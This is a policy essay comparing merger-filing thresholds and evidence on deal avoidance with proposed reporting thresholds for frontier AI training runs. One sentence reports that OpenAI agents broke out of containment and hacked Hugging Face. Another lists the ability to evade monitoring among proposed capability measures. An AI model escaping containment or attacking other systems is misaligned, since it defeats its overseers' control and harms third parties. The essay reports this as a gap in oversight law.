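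These models support compulsory reporting for frontier training runs. Voluntary filing mainly saves the cost of handling harmless cases, and there would be few, since Commerce expected its 2024 rule to cover 15 companies at most. Voluntary filing also works partly because companies know more than the agency about how risky their deals are, so the agency can learn something from their decision to file. Before training, a developer may not know whether its model will be dangerous, so the agency would learn less from its decision. Under voluntary filing, the regulator must also be able to find the cases that nobody reports. Customers and newspapers notice mergers, but a developer can train a model in its own data centre without announcing it.

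### Australia's change to compulsory filing

Slides from an earlier talk by Choe and Shekhar list Australia, Chile and the UK as countries with voluntary filing. Chile made filing compulsory in 2017, and Australia did so on 1 January 2026. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) had complained that some companies gave it late or incomplete information, or threatened to complete their mergers before it had finished its review.

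Early figures show a large increase in filings. The ACCC received nearly 450 notifications and waiver applications in six months, compared with about 330 notifications a year under the old informal system (Sinha, 2026, *Australia's new merger regime saw 450 filings in first six months*). The increase came from waiver applications, which are short requests to be excused from a full filing. By the end of June, the ACCC had received 286 of these and 158 full notifications, 13 of which companies had made voluntarily in 2025, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC publishes FY25/26 data on the new merger control regime*. The other 145 notifications were compulsory, equivalent to 290 a year at the same rate, which is fewer than under the old system. Australia's Treasury had expected 50 waiver applications in the first half of 2026, according to the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth.

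Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, compares 50 notifications in the first three months of compulsory filing with 13 in the preceding six months, when filing was voluntary. This comparison exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because companies could still use the old informal system until the end of 2025.

Most deals passed review with little difficulty. The ACCC approved 115 notified deals in the first phase and moved six to a longer second phase. In the first three months it granted 70 waiver applications and refused six. Waiver decisions took 11 business days on average, and first-phase approvals took 18 (Insurance Business' *ACCC reports timely decisions under new merger control regime*). These times exclude the work before filing. Katdare, Zotova and colleagues (2026), in *The Lookback*, report that clients needed longer to prepare, had to answer extensive questions and paid more. Their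 law firm advises companies that file, so it sees these burdens directly but has less reason to notice the benefits. By July the government had proposed amendments, including a change to the rule that automatically voids a deal if the companies fail to notify, according to MinterEllison's *Six months in*.

Six months is too short to show whether competition has improved, but one early case suggests that compulsory filing catches more deals. The ACCC blocked the supermarket chain Coles from leasing a vacant site in Kalgoorlie, a mining town in Western Australia. Gilbert + Tobin say companies would probably not have notified a deal like this under the old system. The new law also requires major supermarkets to report all their acquisitions, including leases, so the result is partly due to the law's wider coverage.

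An AI regulator could copy the waiver used in merger review. It would still be notified of both routine and unusual training runs, but a developer repeating a familiar kind of run could send two pages and get a quick answer. The developer would file the full report only for a run that is much larger or uses a new method.

### The American voluntary arrangements of 2026

The United States has compulsory filing for mergers but has so far chosen voluntary arrangements for frontier AI. By May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These let the government evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

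On 2 June, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a broader framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14.

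Because the order defines coverage by measured ability instead of compute, nobody can determine whether a model is covered until it can be tested. A developer could still contact the government early, but when officials presented the finished framework on 4 August, they reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that the framework limits employees' access to models during the review, requires detailed access logs and excludes open models. A regulator following the logic of the HSR Act would probably have started with open models, since nobody can recall them after release.

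The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so companies outside the process could only guess at its contents (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

This may not be entirely voluntary. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The government reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing fits that argument, though OpenAI had been working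 with government testers since 2024 and might have agreed anyway.

If the think tank is right, companies cooperate voluntarily in the American system for the same reason as in the British one, to avoid something worse. In Britain, however, the law sets out what the CMA can do and how a company can appeal. An American developer has to guess what might lead the government to use export controls, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats competitors alike.

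The September accord adds promises by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which signed it at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its designers intend), to prevent their models from hacking other systems, to use independent auditors and to have a board-level committee review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

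The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 give some reason for caution. The companies' public disclosures afterward were especially poor on protecting model weights. This does not prove their security was poor, since companies may have good reasons to keep the details private. But theft of the weights is the irreversible harm that can happen earliest, and an agency that relies on voluntary disclosure may learn least about it. The accord's reported terms do not require companies to tell the government about a training run before it starts.

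## Where should a reporting threshold sit, and what should it measure?

A filing duty needs an exemption for small cases, because an agency could not read a notice for every corner shop that is sold or every small model that a student trains. Merger laws set the threshold by the price of the deal or the sales of the companies, and most AI laws set it by compute. A deal or training run below the threshold can still do a lot of harm.

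### Deal value and company size in the HSR Act

The HSR Act combines a test of the deal's size with a test of the companies' size. In 2026, companies need not file for a deal worth $133.9 million or less. Above $535.5 million they generally must file, whatever their size. Between those figures they file only if one side has annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. (If the target is not a manufacturer, its sales count only once they reach the higher figure, so the result often depends on its assets.)

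Suppose a drug company with $5 billion in sales buys a research start-up that has $20 million in assets and no revenue. Neither company has to file if the price is $400 million, but both do if it is $600 million. The company-size test therefore exempts some purchases of young companies whose value lies mostly in their prospects.

All four figures are the statute's round numbers ($50 million, $200 million, $100 million and $10 million) multiplied by about 2.68. Since 2005 the FTC has adjusted them every year for the change in gross national product, the total income of the country's residents. Gross national product grows with output as well as prices, so the thresholds have risen faster than inflation. A deal at the threshold today is larger in real terms than one at the threshold in 2005, but it is about the same share of the economy.

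### What happened when Congress raised the line

Amendments that took effect in 2001 raised the main threshold from $15 million to $50 million. (Some accounts give the earlier threshold as $10 million, but that was the Act's minimum size for the smaller company.) As a result, some kinds of deals that companies had to report in 2000 no longer had to be reported in 2002.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this group to study the effect of the filing duty. The method is difference-in-differences, as Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) explains. It takes the change among newly exempt deals and subtracts the change among deals above $50 million, which companies had to report throughout. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups alike, such as the fall in share prices after the dot-com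 boom.

Filings for the newly exempt deals dropped immediately, and investigations of them fell to almost zero. Mergers between competitors in that size range then rose sharply. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) describes a chart comparing these mergers with newly exempt mergers between companies in different industries from 1994 to 2011. The two lines separate clearly after 2001.

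That comparison matters because a general boom in small deals would have raised both lines, as would the savings on fees and lawyers that every newly exempt company enjoyed. But the rise came in the kind of merger most likely to attract an investigation, and Wollmann attributes effectively all of it to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. The American Economic Association estimates that the threshold change concentrated more than $50 billion of output over ten years. The figure for all exempt deals over the whole period is probably above $400 billion.

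According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, the amendments also removed a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares a buyer acquired. The American Economic Association considers the dollar threshold the most important change in practice, so removing the other trigger probably doesn't change the result much.

A more serious problem is that two companies in the same industry may not compete with each other. If a funeral home in Ohio buys one in Arizona, families in both states have as many choices as before. The study also shows that companies merged more, but it doesn't show that customers paid more or received worse service. Truth on the Market raises this last objection in its headline.

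Still, the agencies' choices about what to investigate suggest that risk doesn't disappear below the threshold. In 2020 they investigated 169 of the 1,637 deals companies reported, or about 10%. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) calculates that they investigated about 8.4% of deals no more than $50 million above the threshold. A deal slightly below the threshold is probably about as risky as one slightly above it, and may be riskier if companies structure their riskiest deals to fall below it.

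### Small deals in small markets

In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann later measured the harm directly in the dialysis industry. Dialysis clinics clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients go several times a week, so they need a clinic nearby, and a local market may contain just two clinics worth $3–5 million each. One can buy the other and end local competition without coming close to the HSR threshold. Medicare, the public insurance programme, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality.

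About 4,000 clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report only around half of these changes. Wollmann sorted them by how much each would increase concentration in its local market, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). The HHI is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares, in percentage points. If companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

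(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

In a market of ten equal companies, a merger of two adds 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. In a market of three equal companies, it adds about 2,200.

Among reportable acquisitions, the FTC's response followed this number closely. It almost never acted when a deal barely changed concentration, but it forced the buyer to sell the clinic in nearly 90% of cases where the increase was largest. It almost never acted against exempt acquisitions, even when the deal created a local monopoly. Other things being equal, exemption made enforcement about 90% less likely.

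Patients did worse after the exempt deals that greatly increased concentration. Survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points from 64%. Both measures adjust for how ill the patients were. Both had also been stable before the acquisitions, which makes it less likely that buyers were choosing clinics already in decline.

Wollmann then used a model of the industry to estimate what would have happened if companies had reported every acquisition. The estimated benefits were about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, and the government would have spent about $10 million more. The extra cost is low partly because companies would not have proposed many of the harmful deals if they had to report them.

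The calculation leaves out what companies spend on filing, but including it would not change the answer. Even if each of the roughly 2,000 exempt changes had needed its own $100,000 filing, the total would be $200 million, a tenth of the benefits. The result may not transfer easily to other industries, because dialysis markets are unusually small and easy to define, and the FTC had a routine remedy, which was to order the buyer to sell a clinic.

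A reporting threshold that suits the whole economy can be far too high for one sector, so several states have created separate notice programmes for healthcare. Biden's 2023 order on AI took the same approach, setting a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### Reaching deals below the line

European merger laws traditionally measure turnover (annual sales) rather than deal value. The main EU test requires combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, with at least two of the companies each selling more than €250 million in the EU. A popular service that earns little can be worth billions and still fall below such a test.

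Facebook bought WhatsApp, a messaging service, for $19 billion in 2014. WhatsApp's revenue the previous year had been about $10 million. The European Commission reviewed the deal only because three member states had jurisdiction under their own laws, which allowed Facebook to ask for a single EU review.

Germany and Austria added deal-value tests in 2017. Companies may have to file if the price exceeds €400 million in Germany or €200 million in Austria, even when the target's sales are small. Both countries also require the target to have significant operations within their borders, to avoid notices about expensive companies with no connection to them. This condition is harder to apply than a sales figure. An app may have a million users in Germany but no office, staff or revenue there, and its lawyers have to decide whether those users amount to significant operations.

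Other countries have given their agencies a call-in power, which lets them demand a review of a deal below the threshold. Italy's competition authority has had this power since 2022. It can call in a deal up to six months after closing if the companies meet a minimum size and the authority sees a concrete risk to competition. In 2024 it called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips, and referred the deal to the European Commission, which approved it that December. Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

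The Commission had earlier tried to review deals below the merger thresholds without new legislation. In 2020 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay about $8 billion for Grail, a company developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no European revenue, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor those of any member state. The Commission still encouraged national authorities to refer the deal to it under a clause of the EU Merger Regulation. France did so, five other countries joined, and the Commission prohibited the deal in 2022.

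In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to review Illumina's acquisition of Grail, because a national authority can't refer a deal that its own law gives it no power to examine. The Court emphasised that companies must be able to tell in advance whether they need to notify. Regulators can still have powers to call in deals that fall below the notification thresholds, but a legislature has to create those powers, ideally with a deadline after which companies are safe from review.

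American experience suggests that a call-in power achieves little by itself. The FTC and DOJ can already challenge a merger of any size, but in the dialysis data they almost never acted against mergers exempt from notification, because they could hardly investigate deals they had not heard of. An AI regulator with a call-in power would also need a source of information, such as reports from cloud providers or employees.

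### Two compute lines, and the size of the company

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and the July text of the FRONTIER Act use 10²⁶. If chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the earlier example, and rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. These figures cover only the computation for the run, not salaries or failed experiments, and they depend on which stages of training count.

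The European Commission may also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are equivalent. This power resembles a call-in power, and it avoids the problem in Illumina because the AI Act expressly provides for it.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which appeared soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, defends compute as a first filter. The regulator would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, then restrict only those where the tests found them. Testing every new model instead would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on models very unlikely to be dangerous. Alternatives such as the number of users or demonstrated impact are known only after release, too late for a pre-training report.

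A harm threshold would also trigger reporting too late, and may still miss serious events. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

Some laws measure the company as well as the model. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July FRONTIER text uses both revenue and spending, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan:

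| Tier | What brings a developer in |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Large | Also has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| Very large | Also has gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

The bill measures these amounts over the preceding 36 months and includes the company's affiliates, so a developer can't avoid a tier by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Compute alone decides the lowest tier, but the higher tiers have a revenue condition, which creates the same gap as the HSR test of company size. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors, spent $3 billion on AI and sold nothing would not count as large, although it might be training one of the most capable models. Spending is a better measure than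 revenue because a developer has to spend money before it can train a model but may not earn any until years later.

The policy analysts Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and proposed regulating companies instead of models. A company would come under the law once its annual spending on AI research and development passed a set amount, such as $1 billion. The law would then apply to the whole company, including its security and its use of unreleased models. Nobody would need to settle whether a particular model was trained with slightly more or less than 10²⁶ operations.

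The approach suits duties such as keeping model weights secure. It suits reports filed before training less well, because a large developer starts many training runs, most of them small experiments, and the law would still have to identify which ones to report. It could also miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to train.

California may be moving towards broader coverage. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing both during training and before deployment. If "all" includes small start-ups, the standards would have the drawback that Transformer warned about; otherwise, the legislature will still have to choose a threshold.

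### Frontier models below 10²⁶

Transformer's defence assumed that the most capable language models would continue to be those trained with the most compute, as had been true until 2024. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations.

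These included more than Anthropic's small, cheap models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov quotes the statement as covering "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Nesov guesses that several versions of Claude Opus were below the line, while the larger Fable and Mythos models were probably above it. Anthropic has not published figures for each model, so this is informed speculation.

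If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above 10²⁶ is enough to qualify. But duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover most of its releases, and a rule requiring a report before each training run above 10²⁶ would have missed most of them too. The EU threshold would have covered any that used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

The HSR threshold misses small mergers that are important in small markets, but the 10²⁶ threshold has now missed some of the most advanced models in the whole field, which is a much worse fault in a rule meant for frontier training runs.

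The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 reportedly used a threshold of 10²⁵, which has caused a dispute. Kaplan's disclosure gives a good reason for the lower figure. But the lower figure would also cover smaller developers, who can less easily afford lawyers and auditors than Anthropic can, so a competitor might suspect a commercial motive. That suspicion may be right, but the technical case doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives.

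A lower threshold achieves little if the duties it triggers are weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft bill would let outside evaluators certify themselves and would require the Commerce Department to go to court to stop a dangerous model. It would also prevent the department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. Because the bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

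### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a measure closer to what a model can do. To calculate it, a developer gives the model text that it didn't see in training and records the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. The pretraining loss described earlier is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss.

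The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code. By the time the loss reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Over that period, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to 47%. A change in loss that looks small can therefore accompany a very large change in ability.

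Pachocki wants perplexity to support shared limits on development. Each developer would agree not to go beyond a certain level until it could monitor its models' behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote on X that it was much better than compute alone, because much of recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity captures the efficiency gains made during pretraining.

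Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. Its main weakness is that it does not include reinforcement learning, which comes later. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the evidence, which pairs each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's own index of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
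| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A regulator that ranked these four models by loss would have picked the wrong one. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

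Kaplan also argues that a developer can change the measured loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. A limit on loss would then push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has an interest in the debate, since a shared limit would constrain it too, and the table uses Anthropic's own index. But the OpenAI models in the table are well known, and few people would dispute that o3 was better than GPT-4.5 at hard problems in mathematics and programming.

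An outside estimate supports the main objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among reasoning models with published weights and the same perplexity, capability rose at 52% of the speed of the overall trend, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar for code, web pages and other test text. If it also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress.

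One advantage of perplexity as a filing trigger is that developers can forecast loss from small training runs, so a law could require a report for any run expected to go below a certain loss, however little compute it used. But OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and oaoage notes that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. An agency would need a common set of test text, kept secret so that nobody could train on it. It would also have to measure loss per character or byte, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Even then, the agency would depend on the developer's own forecast. Compute is a poorer guide to ability, but the agency can check it against chips and electricity.

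Kaplan would use several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Rupture Brief says that Kaplan's post also proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, an outside check that OpenAI's essays don't propose. Kaplan's measures are useful for deciding what may happen to a finished model, but most of them can't be used to decide who has to file before training.

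### Which way should the threshold move?

Merger thresholds rise each year with inflation and economic growth. A training compute threshold would instead have to fall over time to keep covering the same level of capability, because each FLOP yields more capability as methods improve.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates this effect by comparing how capable frontier models are with how much compute went into them, then separating the gains due to more compute from the gains due to better software. Using a similar approach, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a certain capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the amount it takes after t years is

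10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

The table also shows the result for a threefold improvement, since such estimates are uncertain. The last column assumes the same chips and price as before, $2 an hour.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, sixfold a year | FLOP needed, threefold a year | Cost of the sixfold case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
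| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $640,000 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations will fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. If the compute falls by a factor of three each year, that happens after about 25 months. Suppose a legislature copied merger law and raised a 10²⁶ threshold by 5% a year. At the faster rate, the threshold after two years would be about 40 times the compute then needed for the same capability.

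Actual progress is less regular than this. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much. The comparison exaggerates how fast the whole field was improving, because Meta had deliberately chosen a simple and less efficient design, but it does show how quickly a strong model can appear below both lines.

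According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the July FRONTIER text would let the Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. Lowering any of them would take another Act of Congress. The EU Act lets the Commission amend its compute threshold in either direction and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so.

One argument for the FRONTIER approach is that an agency that can only raise a threshold can't gradually extend its control to small companies. Developers also know the most that the law will ever require of them. Raising the threshold may also be right if the aim is early warning of models more capable than any before. If the agency examines every model trained with up to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finds nothing dangerous, it will learn little from further notices about models of the same strength and can attend to larger ones.

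But if one of those models turns out to be able to help someone make a biological weapon, the agency needs to know who else is about to train one, and each year that group includes developers with less money. Transformer recognises in a note that the threshold might have to rise for one purpose and fall for the other, and leaves the question open. Lawmakers who let the agency move the threshold only upwards would be assuming that the tests will be reassuring.

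Lowering the threshold to match every gain in efficiency would not work for long either. By the third year in the table, the run costs less than many university research projects, and a general reporting duty at that level would bring in notices from people with no connection to the frontier.

An AI law could use a lower threshold without this result by borrowing the structure of the HSR Act. It could require a report for every run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, it could require one only from companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, regardless of revenue. The Claude models in Kaplan's disclosure would be reportable if they used more than 10²⁵. A university that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ would not have to file. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ would have to be reported even by a laboratory with no sales.

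The threshold would still miss a small company that cheaply reproduced a dangerous capability two years later, but the agency would have had those two years to study the original model. If the danger was real, the agency could set a lower threshold for that kind of model alone, as Biden's executive order did for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, provided the law allowed it.

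## Do companies shape deals to avoid filing?

Companies can avoid filing under the HSR system by lowering the price of a deal or by changing what they buy. If many of them lower the price, an unusual number of deals fall just below the filing threshold, and economists can measure the excess. Changes in what companies buy are harder to measure, because a licence or a round of hiring usually doesn't appear in merger statistics.

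### How a bunching study works

Economists look for bunching, an unusual concentration of deals just below the filing threshold. Nobody can observe what a deal would have cost without the threshold, so they estimate how many deals to expect at each price and compare that with the actual number.

Suppose the threshold is $100 million, and a researcher sorts several years of deals into bands $2 million wide. Larger deals are rarer, so the counts fall steadily, from 60 deals in the band starting at $80 million to 40 in the band ending at $120 million. The researcher sets aside the bands next to the threshold, where avoidance would distort the counts, and fits a curve to the rest. The curve implies about 50 deals between $98 million and $100 million. If the actual number is 70, then

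excess = (70 − 50) ÷ 50 = 40%

A count of 50 typically varies by about 7 in either direction by chance, so 20 extra deals would be good evidence that companies respond to the threshold, but the researcher still couldn't tell which of the 70 deals were the extra 20.

The number of deals just above the threshold helps to explain where the extra deals below it came from. If there are 36 deals in that band instead of the expected 50, companies may have moved 14 deals below the threshold. The other six extra deals may be mergers that nobody would have attempted if they had to file, the response Wollmann found after 2001. Some sellers may also have kept their companies small to make them easier to buy.

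Bunching can also have innocent causes. Negotiators like round numbers, so some deals cluster at $50 million whatever the law requires. Filing means paying fees and lawyers and usually waiting a month, so companies have a reason to avoid it even if their deal is harmless. That reason probably matters often, since the agencies investigate fewer than one in ten deals slightly above the threshold.

### "Stealth Acquisitions"

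In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) studied American mergers and acquisitions from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40% more deals than expected just below the HSR threshold.

Their 2021 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog describes several checks. The excess moved each year when the FTC adjusted the threshold, and there was no excess at the next year's threshold or among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt from filing. Round numbers are therefore an unlikely explanation, because $50 million is just as round after the threshold has moved to $53.1 million.

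The checks don't separate fear of an investigation from a wish to save money and time, since hotel buyers avoid both the fee and the review. But deals just below the threshold were more likely to be between companies in the same industry, especially in the same state and where a few companies dominated. If companies only wanted to save the fee, it would matter little whether they competed with each other. However, a merger between competitors is more likely to draw a second request than one between companies that don't compete, even if it is harmless, so the companies have more reason to avoid the delay. The pattern is therefore stronger evidence that companies avoid review than that their deals would have harmed competition.

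A buyer that wants a lower price has to make it acceptable to the seller, and Kepler and his colleagues found several contract terms that could do this. Suppose a company's owners want $110 million and the filing threshold is $100 million. The buyer offers $97 million in cash plus an earnout, which pays up to $15 million more if sales reach a target. Because the final price depends on future sales, the buyer has to estimate what the company is worth today and has some discretion over the figure. The buyer may also keep the seller's chief executive in a job, extend the insurance that protects the seller's directors against lawsuits, and agree not to claim compensation for small breaches of the contract. All of these terms cost the buyer money, but they don't raise the stated price as cash would.

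Deals just below the threshold used these terms more often, and in those deals public companies paid smaller premiums for private targets. The terms are common in other deals too, so one contract with an earnout is poor evidence of avoidance. A smaller premium could also mean that the target was less attractive. The two findings together are stronger evidence, because the sellers accepted less money up front and were more likely to receive something else.

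The evidence on competition is more mixed. When direct competitors announced one of these deals, the shares of other companies in the industry rose. As with Eckbo and Wier's share-price test, investors may have had other reasons to buy. The study also found higher gross margins (the share of sales left after the cost of the goods) and, in retail, a sharp rise in the average monthly prices of the affected products compared with others. The price rise is the most direct evidence, but companies choose their targets, and some may have bought rivals in markets where prices were about to rise anyway.

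Financial Forum, a Belgian publication, describes a later analysis that again found the excess. The analysis also compared private equity buyers with other buyers, and all-cash deals with other deals.

### "Killer Acquisitions"

A company may buy a competitor's unfinished product to stop its development. Suppose a drug company earns $100 million a year from one medicine, and a start-up could earn $60 million a year from a rival medicine. If the drug company owned both, it might earn only $10 million more than it does now, because most of the new medicine's customers would switch from the old one. Finishing the new medicine might therefore be worth the cost to the start-up but not to the drug company.

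The FTC made this kind of accusation against Questcor, which had a monopoly in a hormone treatment for infantile spasms and other conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the American development rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and didn't develop it.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for the same behaviour across the industry. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies for about 25 years, even after projects changed owners. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's products if it treated the same type of condition and worked in the body in the same way. After an acquisition, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely than other acquired projects to show continued development. Before acquisition, the two groups had been developed at similar rates.

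Among the deals in the paper that were within 5% of the HSR threshold, overlapping deals bunched just below it, while other deals did not. Drug start-ups are usually too small to meet the company-size test, so the upper threshold applies to them. In 2026 the 5% range would run from about $509 million to $562 million.

This comparison tests some of the innocent explanations better than Kepler and his colleagues could. Buyers of overlapping and non-overlapping drugs pay the same fee, wait the same 30 days and like the same round numbers, so both groups should bunch if those are the main reasons for bunching. The comparison doesn't rule out that buyers of overlapping drugs might fear a long investigation of a harmless deal.

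Cunningham and colleagues also compared what happened to the drugs on each side of the threshold. As a check, they repeated the comparison at a false threshold that companies had no reason to avoid. It was based on $150 million instead of $200 million and adjusted each year in the same way. The figures are based on each project's status in June 2017.

| Outcome | Just below the real threshold | Just above it | Just below the false threshold | Just above it |
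|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 1.8% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 93.0% |
| Still active | 3.6% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 2.6% |

The differences in launches and discontinuations are statistically significant at the 5% level at the real threshold, while no difference is significant at the false one. That fits the theory, but much of the gap comes from unusually good results just above the real threshold. The discontinuation rate just below the real threshold is 94.6%, hardly higher than the 93.0% just above the false one. Avoidance could also explain this. If buyers who mean to stop a project keep the price below the threshold, a larger share of the buyers left above it will mean to finish.

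The samples may also be small. The percentages are consistent with one launch among 56 projects below the real threshold and six among 66 above it, or with multiples of those numbers. If there were only 56 projects below the threshold, one more launch would have doubled the rate there. The bunching and the wider comparison of 16,000 projects support the study better than this table does.

A buyer might also stop an overlapping project for other reasons. A buyer that acquires several drugs may keep only the best, but the results were similar when the target had only one. It may want the target's scientists, but only 22% of the inventors eventually worked for the buyer, and they didn't become more productive. It may be buying a failing project cheaply, but there was no sign that development at overlapping targets had slowed before the acquisition or that those targets sold for less.

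*Killing Innovation*, a law article, adds another possible explanation, which is that some problems affect a whole class of drugs. If a buyer learns from its own drug that the class damages the liver, it has a good reason to stop developing the drug it acquired. This explanation is harder to exclude because such problems would affect overlapping drugs most. But the explanation fits less well with another of the study's results, that development fell mainly where few competing drugs existed.

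Economists Incorporated, a consultancy, criticises the definition of overlap in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. The study does not count two antidepressants as overlapping if they work through different mechanisms, although a doctor might choose between them. This could make the study's estimate too low, because some projects bought to prevent competition would be in the comparison group.

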